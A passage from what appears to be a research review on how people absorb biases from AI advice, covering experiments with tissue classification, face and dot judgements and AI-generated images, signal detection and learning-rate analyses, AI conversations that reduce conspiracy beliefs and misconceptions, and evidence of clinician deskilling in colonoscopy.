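| Vicente and colleagues, 2025, medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% | 76% and 39% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% | More often after using the AI |

The error rates with the AI on are almost identical, but the rates after it was turned off vary a good deal. Subtracting the errors people would have made anyway, about 45 to 87 per cent of the extra errors persisted without the AI. The rest depended on the label being on the screen, and could have come from automation bias, belief revision or compliance.

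In the 2026 experiment, 81 per cent of the unwarned group noticed that the AI made mistakes. On average they estimated its error rate at 19.3 per cent, close to the true rate of 16.7 per cent, but this didn't tell them which samples it was wrong about.

These replications use the same task and share at least one researcher, and the same pair wrote two of the three papers. The result repeats with different participants and with the mistake reversed. Glickman and Sharot is the best source of evidence from another laboratory and from very different tasks.

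### Answering before the AI does

Glickman and Sharot ran a series of experiments with 1,401 people in total. In the first, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. This task is hard, unlike the tissue task, and the people whose answers trained the AI were right only 63 per cent of the time.

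Those people also had a slight bias of their own, answering "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on their 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65 per cent of new sets. The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were so inconsistent. When a picture gives little indication of what the label will be, a program can improve its predictions by favouring the more common label. When trained on random labels, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", the network gave that answer every time. When trained on accurate labels with the same proportion of "more sad", it did not exaggerate the bias.

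Fifty new participants then worked with the biased network. They first judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, people who could change their answer without seeing anyone else's did so only 4 per cent of the time.

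The test for learned bias used only the answers that people gave before they saw the AI's. Over all 300 sets, 56.3 per cent of these answers were "more sad", a higher share than at baseline. The share rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block of 50 sets to 61.4 per cent in the last. By then participants had moved about three-quarters of the way from their baseline to the AI's rate of 65 per cent.

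Participants couldn't have copied these answers from the AI, because they gave each one before the AI's answer to that set of faces appeared. They had also judged 150 sets alone beforehand. This long practice evidently did not prevent them from learning the bias, which helps answer the question that the tissue experiments left open.

### AI answers and human answers

The same bias might develop with any partner who keeps saying "more sad", so Glickman and Sharot gave other participants answers that came from people. They also misled some participants about the source, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing that an AI gave them. Each group had 50 people.

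| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | Switched when the partner disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

People switched about twice as often, or more, when they thought their partner was an AI. Who actually gave the answers had much less effect on switching. The learned bias, a rise in "more sad" answers, depended more on whether the answers came from the AI than on whether participants believed they did, although that belief also made the bias grow faster.

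Participants who saw human answers labelled as an AI's switched their answers almost as readily as those who saw the real AI's, but acquired less than half as much bias. This is some of the best evidence that induced belief revision and learned bias are separate effects. If learned bias came only from repeatedly changing one's mind, the two groups should have had much more similar levels of bias.

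The experiment is less informative about whether people learn more bias from machines than from other people. The human answers were "more sad" only about 55 per cent of the time, so there was less bias to learn. They also came from 50 different people, six answers from each, and were probably less consistent than the AI's. A single colleague with a strong and steady bias might influence people as much as the network did. Glickman and Sharot's explanation is that AI judgements contain less random variation than human ones, which makes any pattern in them, including a bias, easier to learn.

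### Learning from biased and accurate estimates

In their second main experiment, Glickman and Sharot replaced the two possible answers with a scale. Participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. Bias was the average difference between the estimate and the truth:

bias = sum of (estimate − true percentage) / number of trials.

Suppose the true percentages on three trials are 40, 50 and 60, and someone estimates 45, 48 and 68. The differences are +5, −2 and +8, so the bias is 11 ÷ 3, or about 3.7 points to the right. Glickman and Sharot also calculated the average error, which ignores the direction of each mistake. Here it is (5 + 2 + 8) ÷ 3, or 5 points. A person who is 10 points too high on one trial and 10 too low on the next has an average error of 10 points but no bias.

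After 30 trials alone, 120 people worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each. One was always right. Another overestimated the rightward movement by an average of 25 points. The third was about as far off as the biased one, but its mistakes went in both directions. On each trial, participants gave their own estimate and then decided how much weight to give it and the algorithm's estimate in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's estimate only after that, so they had to rely on their general impression of the algorithm.

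With the biased algorithm, participants' own bias was 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 when they had worked alone. The algorithm with scattered errors produced no significant bias, even though its estimates were just as inaccurate. This supports the idea that people learn a bias from mistakes that form a pattern, not from mistakes in general.

An increase of 2 points is small compared with the algorithm's 25, but participants had only 30 trials with it. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about 1 point per block.

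People learned from good advice in the same way. With the accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and in a five-block follow-up the improvement averaged 3.6 points. Participants again gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they had improved at the task and were not just copying. Vicente and colleagues mention a similar result outside the laboratory. Shin and colleagues analysed how people play the board game Go and found that players' own decisions became more accurate and more creative after the AI program AlphaGo arrived.

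Participants misjudged how much each algorithm had influenced them. They reported that the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had affected them equally. This comparison needs some care because it sets a gain in accuracy against an increase in bias, which the researchers had to convert to a common scale. Still, the result suggests that asking people whether an AI has biased them is not a reliable way to find out.

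### Pictures of financial managers

The third main experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed White men. For comparison, men of any race make up 44.3 per cent of financial managers in the United States.

One hundred people then looked at sets of six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times. Half of them next saw 100 screens, each showing three of the generated pictures for 1.5 seconds, and the other half saw abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the choices.

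People who saw the generated pictures chose White men 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing them and 38.2 per cent afterwards. In the control group, the figure fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

This is the only one of Glickman and Sharot's three main experiments that tested people after the AI's output had stopped. It is also the least like taking advice, because the pictures were not recommendations about any of the faces and there was no correct choice. Participants knew that the pictures were supposed to show financial managers, so some may have treated them as information about the profession and answered accordingly. The control group saw no pictures of people. Ordinary photographs with the same share of White men might have had the same effect, in which case the AI matters mainly because it can produce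 so many such pictures.

### What each design leaves open

The tissue experiments removed the advice altogether, while the faces and dots experiments measured people's answers between one piece of advice and the next. Both designs can detect learned bias, but each has a weakness.

In the faces experiment, participants knew that the AI's answer was coming. Someone who expected it to be "more sad" could have complied in advance, giving that answer without believing it to avoid a disagreement. Glickman and Sharot paid a bonus for good performance, which gave people some reason to report what they saw, but a person who thought the AI was usually right might have tried to predict its answer to earn the bonus. The AI also reinforced the bias after every answer, so it never had to last more than a few seconds without support.

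Neither problem arises in the tissue experiments, because the AI was off and the participants knew it. But those participants had worked with a label above every sample, and some may not have gone back to examining the cells properly. This concern doesn't apply to the faces experiment, where people had to form their own judgement every time.

Anticipating the AI's answer therefore cannot explain the results of the tissue experiments, and lack of practice at checking cannot explain the results with faces. Unless two unrelated problems happened to produce similar results, at least some people had learned the AI's bias.

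A further problem is that a change in people's answers can look like a gain or a loss depending on which cases the researchers include. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues show this with another 2026 experiment, by Cabitza and Vicente, which tested whether 289 medical students could learn a correct diagnostic sign that nobody had told them about. In a later phase without the AI, students who had received feedback on every answer were right on 55.8 per cent of the cases that depended on the sign, compared with 48.0 per cent for students who had received only the AI's advice.

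The correct answer to every one of those cases was "positive". The students with feedback did worse than the other group on the cases that depended on signs they already knew (74 per cent correct, compared with 78), and overall accuracy was nearly the same in both groups. The students with feedback may have learned the new sign, or they may just have become readier to say "positive". The tissue experiments mostly avoid this problem because they included clear cases of both kinds and reversed the meaning of the colours for some participants.

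### How long the bias lasts

Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term", but their experiments can't establish this because they tested people without the AI only straight after the phase with it. In the 2026 version, the whole experiment averaged about 13 minutes. Within that short period the bias seems fairly stable, since in the third experiment from 2023 people made about as many errors on the last five 40/60 samples without the AI as on the first five.

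The image experiment also took place within a single session. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned bias lasts, and suggest that this may depend on how long people use the AI, how noticeable its bias is and what they think of AI in general. Vicente and colleagues call for tests after a "washout period", an interval without the AI that gives any temporary effect time to fade.

The dots experiment gives weak evidence that the bias can fade quickly. Participants used the three algorithms in one of three orders, and in two of those orders the algorithm with scattered errors came directly after the biased one. If the learned bias had persisted at full strength, it should have raised the average bias in the next block. That average was 1.2 points, not significantly above the 0.6 points that people showed when they worked alone. But people had used the biased algorithm for only 30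 trials, and the next algorithm's estimates, which were right on average, may have corrected the bias.

Other kinds of influence from an AI can last much longer. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a 2026 experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology. Those who discussed their misconception with an AI that tried to correct it still believed it less two months later than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral. However, they had heard arguments against a particular claim, which they could remember and repeat, while someone who has picked up a bias from a series of labels may not be aware of it.

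Evidence from clinical work is scarcer. The clinicians whose decisions changed in the case study by Kwong and colleagues had been using a model that predicted obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes a child's kidney swell. According to Vicente and Matute, Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively guessed which criteria the model used. This suggests that experts can learn from a model in ordinary practice without anyone intending it. But clinicians who see a model's predictions week after week keep renewing what they learned, as the participants in the faces experiment did. A lasting change in their decisions therefore doesn't show how long the effect would persist without the model.

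## What is learned: a rule, a criterion or a habit

When the clinician calls a new 40/60 sample positive with the AI switched off, several changes could explain her mistake. She may have a new rule, such as "a sample with only slightly more light cells than dark is positive". She may still follow the original rule but need less evidence before she says "positive", which is a shift in her criterion. She may have come to expect more disease, because the AI called 40 of the 60 samples positive when only 30 were. Or she may have lost the habit of examining the tissue without learning anything about it.

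Vicente and Matute consider that the labels may have trained people to classify samples in a new way, and that people may have been slow to start checking again. The possible changes lead to different predictions about what the clinician will do next.

| What has changed | New samples | Errors as she works without the AI | Test some weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her rule | Wrong wherever the new rule gives a different answer, but only in this task | Steady | Errors remain if she remembers the new rule |
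| Her criterion | More "positive" answers wherever the evidence is close, perhaps in other tasks too | Steady, or slowly falling | Fewer errors, if the criterion drifts back |
| Her expectation of how common disease is | More "positive" answers, above all where the evidence is weak | Falling, if she notices how few samples look diseased | Depends on how much disease she expects among the new patients |
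| Her habit of checking | Mistakes in both directions | Many at first, then falling | Few errors, because she starts afresh |

None of the tissue experiments tested the predictions in the last column.

### A slow return to checking

The slow-return explanation is that people need time to redirect their attention when the labels disappear, and they make mistakes in the meantime. Vicente and Matute point out that these mistakes should then become rarer, but in their third experiment the mistakes didn't become rarer over 40 unaided samples. People also tended to classify the evenly mixed samples in the direction of the AI's error, which Vicente and Matute take as further evidence of training.

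Neither result is decisive. Someone who gets no feedback, like the medical students in the 2025 experiment, has little reason to start checking again, so a return to checking could be too slow to show in the results. And someone who glances at an evenly mixed sample and guesses might choose the answer the AI gave most often.

The direction of the errors is better evidence. If people were hardly looking, they should have missed some slight dark majorities as well as slight light ones. In the third experiment, people who had just used the AI got almost all of the 60/40 samples right, where the majority was slightly dark. They also got 95 per cent of the 30/70 samples right, so they were looking closely enough to recognise a clear light majority. They could still have been saving effort by glancing at each sample and calling it positive unless it was plainly light, but that would still be a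 shift in criterion.

Other evidence fits both explanations. While the labels were on the screen, people made more errors on the last five 40/60 samples than on the first five. Vicente and Matute suggest that people were monitoring the samples less, through fatigue, habit or growing trust, but gradual learning would produce the same rise. Vicente and colleagues found that medical students who reported following the AI more closely made more errors after it was switched off (a correlation of 0.63). Those students had more practice both at not checking and at giving the AI's answers.

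Response times might help separate the two. Compared with people who never had the AI, those who barely look at the cells should answer faster, while those who examine the cells and apply a different criterion should take about as long.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart (their sensitivity) from how much evidence they require before saying "yes" (their criterion). Suppose the clinician could express how diseased each sample looks to her as a number. These numbers average −1 for healthy samples and +1 for diseased samples, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. She says "positive" whenever the number is above her criterion.

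If her criterion is 0, she correctly calls 84 per cent of diseased samples positive (hits) and wrongly calls 16 per cent of healthy samples positive (false alarms). If she lowers her criterion to −0.5, her hit rate rises to 93 per cent and her false alarm rate to 31 per cent.

An experimenter can't see the impressions but can work back from the answers:

sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

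criterion = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(0.84) is about 1, *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.16) is about −1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84% | 93% |
| False alarms | 16% | 31% |
| Sensitivity | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Criterion | 0 | −0.5 |
| Correct, with equal numbers of diseased and healthy samples | 84% | 81% |

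The clinician is no better than before at telling diseased samples from healthy ones, and she makes more mistakes overall. But her score on diseased samples has risen from 84 to 93 per cent, so an experimenter who tested her only on those might conclude that she had learned something. Her score on healthy samples has fallen from 84 to 69 per cent, and someone who tested her only on those might conclude that she had lost a skill.

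The same calculation works for the tissue experiments if a "positive" answer counts as a hit on a 60/40 sample and as a false alarm on a 40/60 sample. In the third experiment, people who had not yet used the AI had a hit rate of 96 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent, which gives a sensitivity of 3.2 and a criterion of −0.1. People who had just used it had rates of 99 and 33 per cent, which gives a sensitivity of 2.8 and a criterion of −0.9. The criterion shifted a lot, much more than sensitivity did. Some of the fall in sensitivity may come from averaging people who had shifted a lot with people who had not shifted at all.

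Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues observe that the AI's error amounts to a shifted threshold. It called a sample positive if at least 40 per cent of its cells were dark, when the correct threshold was 50 per cent. Someone who learned this as a rule would therefore give almost the same answers as someone who had become readier to say "positive", and the tissue task can't easily distinguish the two. A second task about a different disease that had nothing to do with colour could distinguish them, because a rule about dark cells should make no difference there, while a general readiness to say "positive" might.

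Vicente and colleagues seem undecided about how aware people are of what they learn. They describe trainees as adopting poor criteria "unconsciously", but they also write that participants seemed able to grasp the AI's underlying rule just by repeatedly seeing samples paired with labels, without any explanation from the AI. They asked the students how helpful, accurate and trustworthy the AI was, how far they had followed it and whether they had noticed errors. They did not ask how the students decided what to call a sample, which might have revealed whether anyone had a new rule in mind.

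### When better scores may not mean more knowledge

The distinction matters most for Cabitza and Vicente's experiment with a hidden diagnostic sign, where the learning was supposed to be beneficial. One group of students had only the AI's advice (70 students), a second was also told after each case whether they and the AI had been right (57), and a third saw how confident the AI was (94).

| Correct without the AI | Advice | Advice and confidence | Advice and feedback |
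|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cases that depended on the hidden sign | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| 40 cases that depended on known signs | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| All 70 cases | 65% | 66% | 66% |

Cabitza and Vicente concluded that feedback had helped students learn the hidden sign. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and confirmed that the students with feedback did better on the 30 cases, by 7.8 percentage points compared with advice alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 15.1) and by 9.6 points compared with advice and confidence (3.1 to 16.1). But because all 30 cases were positive, students would also have scored higher if they had lowered their criterion, for instance by answering "positive" when they saw only one of the signs they knew.

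The lower scores on the other cases fit this explanation. Students with feedback got about 2.3 more of the hidden-sign cases right than students who had advice alone, but about 1.6 fewer of the known-sign cases, a net gain of less than one case in 70. A criterion shift that raised "positive" answers from 48 to 56 per cent would lower a score of 78 per cent on negative cases to about 72 per cent. The observed fall to 74 per cent is roughly what a criterion shift alone would produce if most of the known-sign cases were negative.

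This doesn't prove that the students learned nothing about the hidden sign. Some may have learned it while others only became readier to say "positive". To find out, researchers would need negative cases that looked like the 30 hidden-sign cases but lacked the sign. Students who had learned the sign would mistakenly call fewer of these cases positive than students who had only become readier to say "positive".

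The comparison itself is also open to some doubt, because the researchers assigned students to conditions by birth month instead of at random. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues accept this only on the assumption that birth month is unrelated to students' performance.

Even if only the criterion moved, feedback may have taught the students something true. A student who repeatedly calls cases negative and then learns they were positive has good reason to conclude that disease is more common than the known signs suggest. Saying "positive" more often then makes sense, although the student still can't tell which doubtful cases are diseased.

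### Expecting one answer more often

A criterion may shift because a person's expectations have changed. By Bayes' rule, people should require less evidence for an answer that they expect to be correct more often. In signal detection terms, the best criterion moves down from zero by the log odds of that answer, divided by sensitivity. The same expectation should therefore shift the criterion much more in a hard task, where sensitivity is low, than in an easy one.

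In the third tissue experiment, the AI called 28 of its 40 samples positive. Someone who took this to mean that 70 per cent of patients had the disease would put the odds of disease at 7 to 3. Dividing the natural logarithm of these odds, 0.85, by a sensitivity of 3.2 gives a criterion shift of only about 0.26. That shift would raise false alarms from 7 to about 11 per cent, but the observed rate was 33 per cent. A general belief that disease is common therefore explains only a small part of the bias. People may instead have come to expect mixed-looking samples to be positive, since the AI had called every 60/40 and every 40/60 sample positive, but an expectation that specific is hardly different from a rule.

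In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sets of faces, a general expectation would be more than enough to explain the bias. People were right only about 63 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.66, and the AI answered "more sad" for 65 per cent of the sets. Someone who believed that 65 per cent of the sets really were more sad, and applied Bayes' rule, would have answered "more sad" about 81 per cent of the time. Participants did so 61 per cent of the time in the last block. They might have held this expectation only weakly, or given it too little weight.

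Participants' behaviour before they interacted with the AI also suggests that they kept some track of how often they gave each answer. The people whose answers trained the network said "more sad" 56.7 per cent of the time in their first block and 51.9 per cent in later blocks. Other participants, when practising alone, also favoured "more sad" at first and then did so less. Both groups may have assumed that the two answers should be about equally common and evened theirs out. An AI that keeps answering "more sad" could change what people regard as a normal proportion.

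People in the dots experiment could similarly have formed a false expectation about the average. The biased algorithm's estimates averaged about 75 per cent rightward movement, when the true average was about 50. A person unsure of what they had seen might reasonably have adjusted their own estimate a little towards 75.

### Learning a little from each answer

People need not work out a rule or a percentage to acquire a bias. They could adjust slightly each time they see an answer that differs from their own. A simple version of this idea, called error-driven learning, has one equation:

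*b* becomes *b* + *a*(*d* − *b*).

Here *b* is the person's tilt, *d* is the advisor's tilt, and *a* is the learning rate, the share of the remaining gap that the person closes each time. Suppose a person starts with no tilt, the advisor's estimates are 25 points too high, and *a* is 0.01. After one answer the person's tilt is 0.25 points. The gap is now 24.75 points, so the next answer adds slightly less, and after two answers the tilt is just under 0.5. After thirty it is

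25 × (1 − 0.99³⁰) ≈ 6.5 points.

If the advisor's errors go in both directions, some answers raise the tilt and others lower it, so it stays near zero on average. This matches the result for the algorithm with scattered errors.

Glickman and Sharot report that a computational learning model also supported their view that people learned to be biased, and did not just adopt the AI's judgements. The equation here does not come from their model, but it roughly illustrates how fast people learned.

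People begin with no tilt, so a tilt of 6.5 points at the end of thirty trials means an average of about 3.3 points over those trials. In the dots experiment, participants' average bias rose by only 2 points, which implies a learning rate of about 0.006. A rate of 0.005 fits the faces well. It would produce 57.3 per cent "more sad" answers over all 300 sets and 61.4 per cent in the last block, and the actual figures were 56.3 and 61.4.

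The equation does less well over a longer period. In the follow-up with five blocks of dots, a learning rate of 0.006 would give an average tilt of 8.5 points, growing by about 3 points per block (assuming 30 trials in each). The actual average was 5 points, growing by about 1 per block. Something seems to have held the participants back, and the likeliest candidate is the dots themselves, which they continued to see. A second term can represent this:

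*b* becomes *b* + *a*(*d* − *b*) − *fb*,

where *f* is how strongly the person's own evidence pulls the tilt back to zero. The tilt then levels off at *ad*/(*a* + *f*), well short of the advisor's. With *a* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.03, it levels off at 6.25 points, and over five blocks it averages 5.2 points and grows by about 0.8 per block. These values are chosen to fit, so they don't confirm the explanation, but they show that a small, steady pull would be sufficient. It might also help to explain why so little of the bias seemed to carry over from the biased algorithm to the next one.

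Without the AI, only the pull would remain, and with *f* = 0.03 it would shrink a tilt by about 60 per cent over 30 trials. Errors in the third tissue experiment did not fade like this. Perhaps the people still making them had settled on a rule and had no reason to think that the samples contradicted it. A gradual tilt may better describe the faces and dots experiments, where nobody could be sure what they had seen.

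### Does AI make people learn faster?

Glickman and Sharot (2024) argue in *AI-induced hyper-learning in humans* that people learn from AI much as they learn from one another, but may do so faster and more efficiently. They give three reasons for this "hyper-learning": AI answers are more consistent than human ones; AI can process more data, which helps it produce persuasive arguments; and in some domains people believe AI knows more than humans do.

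Persuasive arguments can't have contributed to the results with tissue, faces or dots, because those systems gave only labels or numbers. The other two reasons could both apply, and each would have to raise the learning rate in the equation.

Consistency has no such role in the simple equation. With a fixed learning rate, a person acquires the same average tilt from an advisor who is always 25 points too high as from one who varies widely but is 25 points too high on average. Consistency speeds up learning only if people learn more from reliable sources, as a rational learner would. If a person's uncertainty about their own tilt has a standard deviation of 5 points and the advisor's answers have a standard deviation of 10, the best initial learning rate is 5² ÷ (5² + 10²), or 0.2. If the advisor's standard deviation is 30, the best initial rate is about 0.03.

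The experiment with faces is a partial test. The AI's answers were about 15 points above an even split and the human answers about 5, so it is fairer to compare what share of the bias in the answers participants learned. Participants who thought they were seeing an AI's answers acquired about 43 per cent of the bias when the answers did come from an AI, and 50 per cent when they came from people. Participants who thought they were seeing a person's answers acquired about 26 per cent of the AI's bias and 18 per cent of the human bias.

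On this measure, believing that the source was an AI made a large difference, and it is unclear whether the source itself made any. This supports the argument about perceived superiority more than the one about consistency. But the shares are very uncertain because each group had only 50 people. For example, the 50 per cent figure comes from a rise of 2.5 points with a confidence interval of 1 to 5, so the true share could be from 20 to 100 per cent.

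A better test of consistency would compare two algorithms with the same average bias, one steady and one erratic. In the dots experiment, the steady algorithm was biased and the erratic one was not, so the results can't show whether variation slows the learning of a bias. If people also learned as much from a single person who was as biased and steady as the network, "hyper-learning" would describe how people learn from consistent advisors in general, and AI would be special only because it is consistent so often.

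### Is it rational to learn the bias?

Learning quickly from a source that knows more is usually good, but how well this justifies learning an AI's bias depends on the task.

The defence is most convincing for the faces. The biased network was right about 66 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the people it learned from. But becoming readier to say "more sad" didn't give participants the network's ability to tell the sets apart. For someone who is right 63 per cent of the time, the bias participants had reached by the last block would lower accuracy to about 62.4 per cent. It was reasonable for them to learn from the network, but what they are known to have learned didn't help them. The loss of accuracy was very small, which may be one reason they didn't notice it.

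In the dots experiment, the biased algorithm was wrong by about 25 points on average, while people working alone were wrong by about 15. Participants couldn't easily have known that the algorithm was less accurate than they were. If an algorithm's estimates are consistently 25 points above a person's own, the person can't tell from the difference alone whether the algorithm is too high or they are too low. Someone who thought the two equally likely should expect their own estimates to be 12.5 points too low on average, so an adjustment of 2 to 5 points seems cautious.

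The defence is weakest for the tissue samples. In the second experiment, people without the AI were correct about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the AI. Everyone had passed a test on the correct rule, and most of those who used the AI noticed its mistakes. They had little reason to think that its advice reflected information about 40/60 samples that the instructions had left out.

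Consistency makes this problem worse, because an AI that makes the same mistake on every 40/60 sample is as consistent as one that is always right. Consistency is a sensible guide to quality when errors are random, since a source that gives conflicting answers must be wrong some of the time. The participants who improved with the accurate algorithm and those who became biased with the inaccurate one may have been learning in the same way. They would have needed the correct answers to know which kind of algorithm they had.

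## What else remains when the advice is gone

A simple test for learned bias is to switch off the AI and count the errors that remain. By this test, a clinician who still gets 40/60 samples wrong has learned the AI's bias. The test works fairly well in the tissue task, where there are few other plausible explanations, but in most settings there are several. People may still believe what the AI told them about a particular case. They may have become worse at the task in general, or less willing to try. Or their ability may be unchanged, and they perform worse only because they no longer have a useful tool.

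A learned bias doesn't have to last, either. The one in the dots experiment may have faded within minutes.

A stronger sign of learned bias is that, on new cases, people who had the advisor err in its direction more often than people who didn't. Because the cases are new, people can't be repeating what the advisor told them about those cases. A general loss of skill is an unlikely cause of errors that lean the advisor's way, because it should produce mistakes of every kind. The comparison group shows how many of the errors people would have made anyway.

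### Beliefs that outlast the conversation

Some of the best evidence that an AI can change a belief for months comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory by responding to that evidence, in three rounds that took about eight minutes in total. A control group talked to the AI about a neutral topic.

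In the first study, with 774 people, belief in the chosen theory fell by 21 per cent after the debunking conversation and by 1 per cent after the neutral one. Belief in the debunking group had not measurably recovered ten days or two months later.

By the simple rule, this would count as learned bias. But the participants were answering the same question as before, about a claim that the AI had discussed with them. They had changed their minds and not changed back, so this was induced belief revision that lasted. (It was probably also an improvement. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the AI's conversations as true.)

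In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025; journal version 2026), Corbett and Tangen adapted the method to misconceptions about psychology. Participants rated 16 false claims, such as that we use only 10 per cent of our brains, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each person then discussed their strongest misconception with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a textbook-style passage about it, or had a neutral conversation with the AI. The table gives the average ratings of those who completed every test.

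| | Before | Straight after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest misconception: AI dialogue | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Strongest misconception: textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Strongest misconception: neutral conversation | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |
| The other 15: AI dialogue | 45 | 43 | 41 | 40 |
| The other 15: textbook passage | 48 | 45 | 45 | 46 |
| The other 15: neutral conversation | 44 | 42 | 42 | 43 |

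The AI dialogue had a lasting effect only on the misconception that people had discussed. Corbett and Tangen had predicted a broader effect, but after two months people's belief in the other 15 misconceptions had hardly changed, and the three groups did not differ reliably. For example, someone could stop believing the 10 per cent myth and remain just as ready to believe that body language gives liars away.

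The conspiracy dialogues did have a small effect of that broader kind. On widespread conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered, average belief fell by 3.05 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.64 in the control group. Two months later, the debunking group was still 2.46 points below where it had started. Corbett and Tangen suggest that the difference arises because conspiracy theories tend to support one another, so doubt about one can spread, whereas psychology myths are mostly isolated errors.

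### Where a belief becomes a tilt

Events that happen after the conversation are a stricter test, because the AI can't have told anyone what to think of them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that made this test possible. Within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, the researchers recruited 472 people who suspected a conspiracy. Some talked to an AI that argued against it, while others read a list of known facts or discussed something irrelevant with the AI. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,042 people after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both times, the debunking conversation lowered people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points compared with the irrelevant one.

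Two months after the first attempt on Trump, a gunman hid on Trump's property and was charged with attempted assassination. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this new event would stay hidden from most people. The second event in the Kirk study was a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what people believed about the attack, but it lowered their belief in general conspiracy claims, such as that hidden groups control world events, by 3.3 points, which was barely statistically significant.

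The Trump result looks like a learned bias because it concerns a new case, goes in the advisor's direction and was measured against a control group. The content of the conversations may help explain why the effect carried over. Almost nobody knew anything about the first gunman, so the AI argued more from general advice, such as being cautious when little is known and relying on credible sources, which applies equally well to the next event. In the Kirk conversations, the AI could draw more on the facts of the case.

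But the two attempts on Trump were much more alike than Kirk's murder and the church attack. Someone who had come to believe that a lone gunman acted in July had some reason to expect another in September. They could have inferred this from their revised belief without having any general bias.

This distinction is harder to draw when one case is evidence about another. In the tissue task, one patient's sample is no evidence about the next patient's, so a change across samples must come from how the person judges them. With conspiracy theories, researchers could check whether the effect extends to conspiracies that really happened. A general bias towards disbelief should lower belief in those as well, while better reasoning should not. About 1 per cent of participants in the 2024 studies named a true conspiracy as the one they believed in, and the AI did not measurably reduce their belief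 in it. This is encouraging, but it comes from very few people and covers only the conspiracy each of them discussed.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, offer a vocabulary for how one belief can spread. In ordinary cognitive offloading, a person hands over a mental task, such as remembering a password. In belief offloading, the person leaves it to the AI to form, maintain or revise a belief. Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions:

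- **Uptake:** the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI said.
- **Formation:** the person reasons or acts on it.
- **Integration:** the belief persists and guides the person in other situations.

In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with a "posh" group, although their own values would have led them to the cheaper Aldi. If the newcomer had asked the chatbot to compare prices and distances and then made their own choice, they would have offloaded only the search.

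Guingrich and colleagues also distinguish local offloading, which affects one belief, from network-level offloading, which also changes the beliefs connected to it. The changes in psychology misconceptions look local, and those in conspiracy beliefs look partly network-level. The distinction helps describe how one revised belief could grow into something like a broader bias, but the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments of its own.

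It also combines cases that this report needs to separate. A person persuaded by good evidence and a person who simply took the AI's word could both meet all three conditions. The medical students in the tissue experiment, however, may have acquired their bias without any belief they could have put into words. And it isn't clear whether a belief has to last, because the formal definition requires all three conditions, but Guingrich and colleagues later allow that the first two may be enough.

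### Worse performance in no particular direction

People may also become less skilled after using an AI, which is a different problem from learning its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible polyps on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed *without* the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients.

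The doctors had no software in either set of procedures, so its absence can't explain the fall, but other changes might. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), so the doctors may have been overworked. The patients may also have differed, since fewer than half of the later patients had a colonoscopy without AI and nobody assigned them at random.

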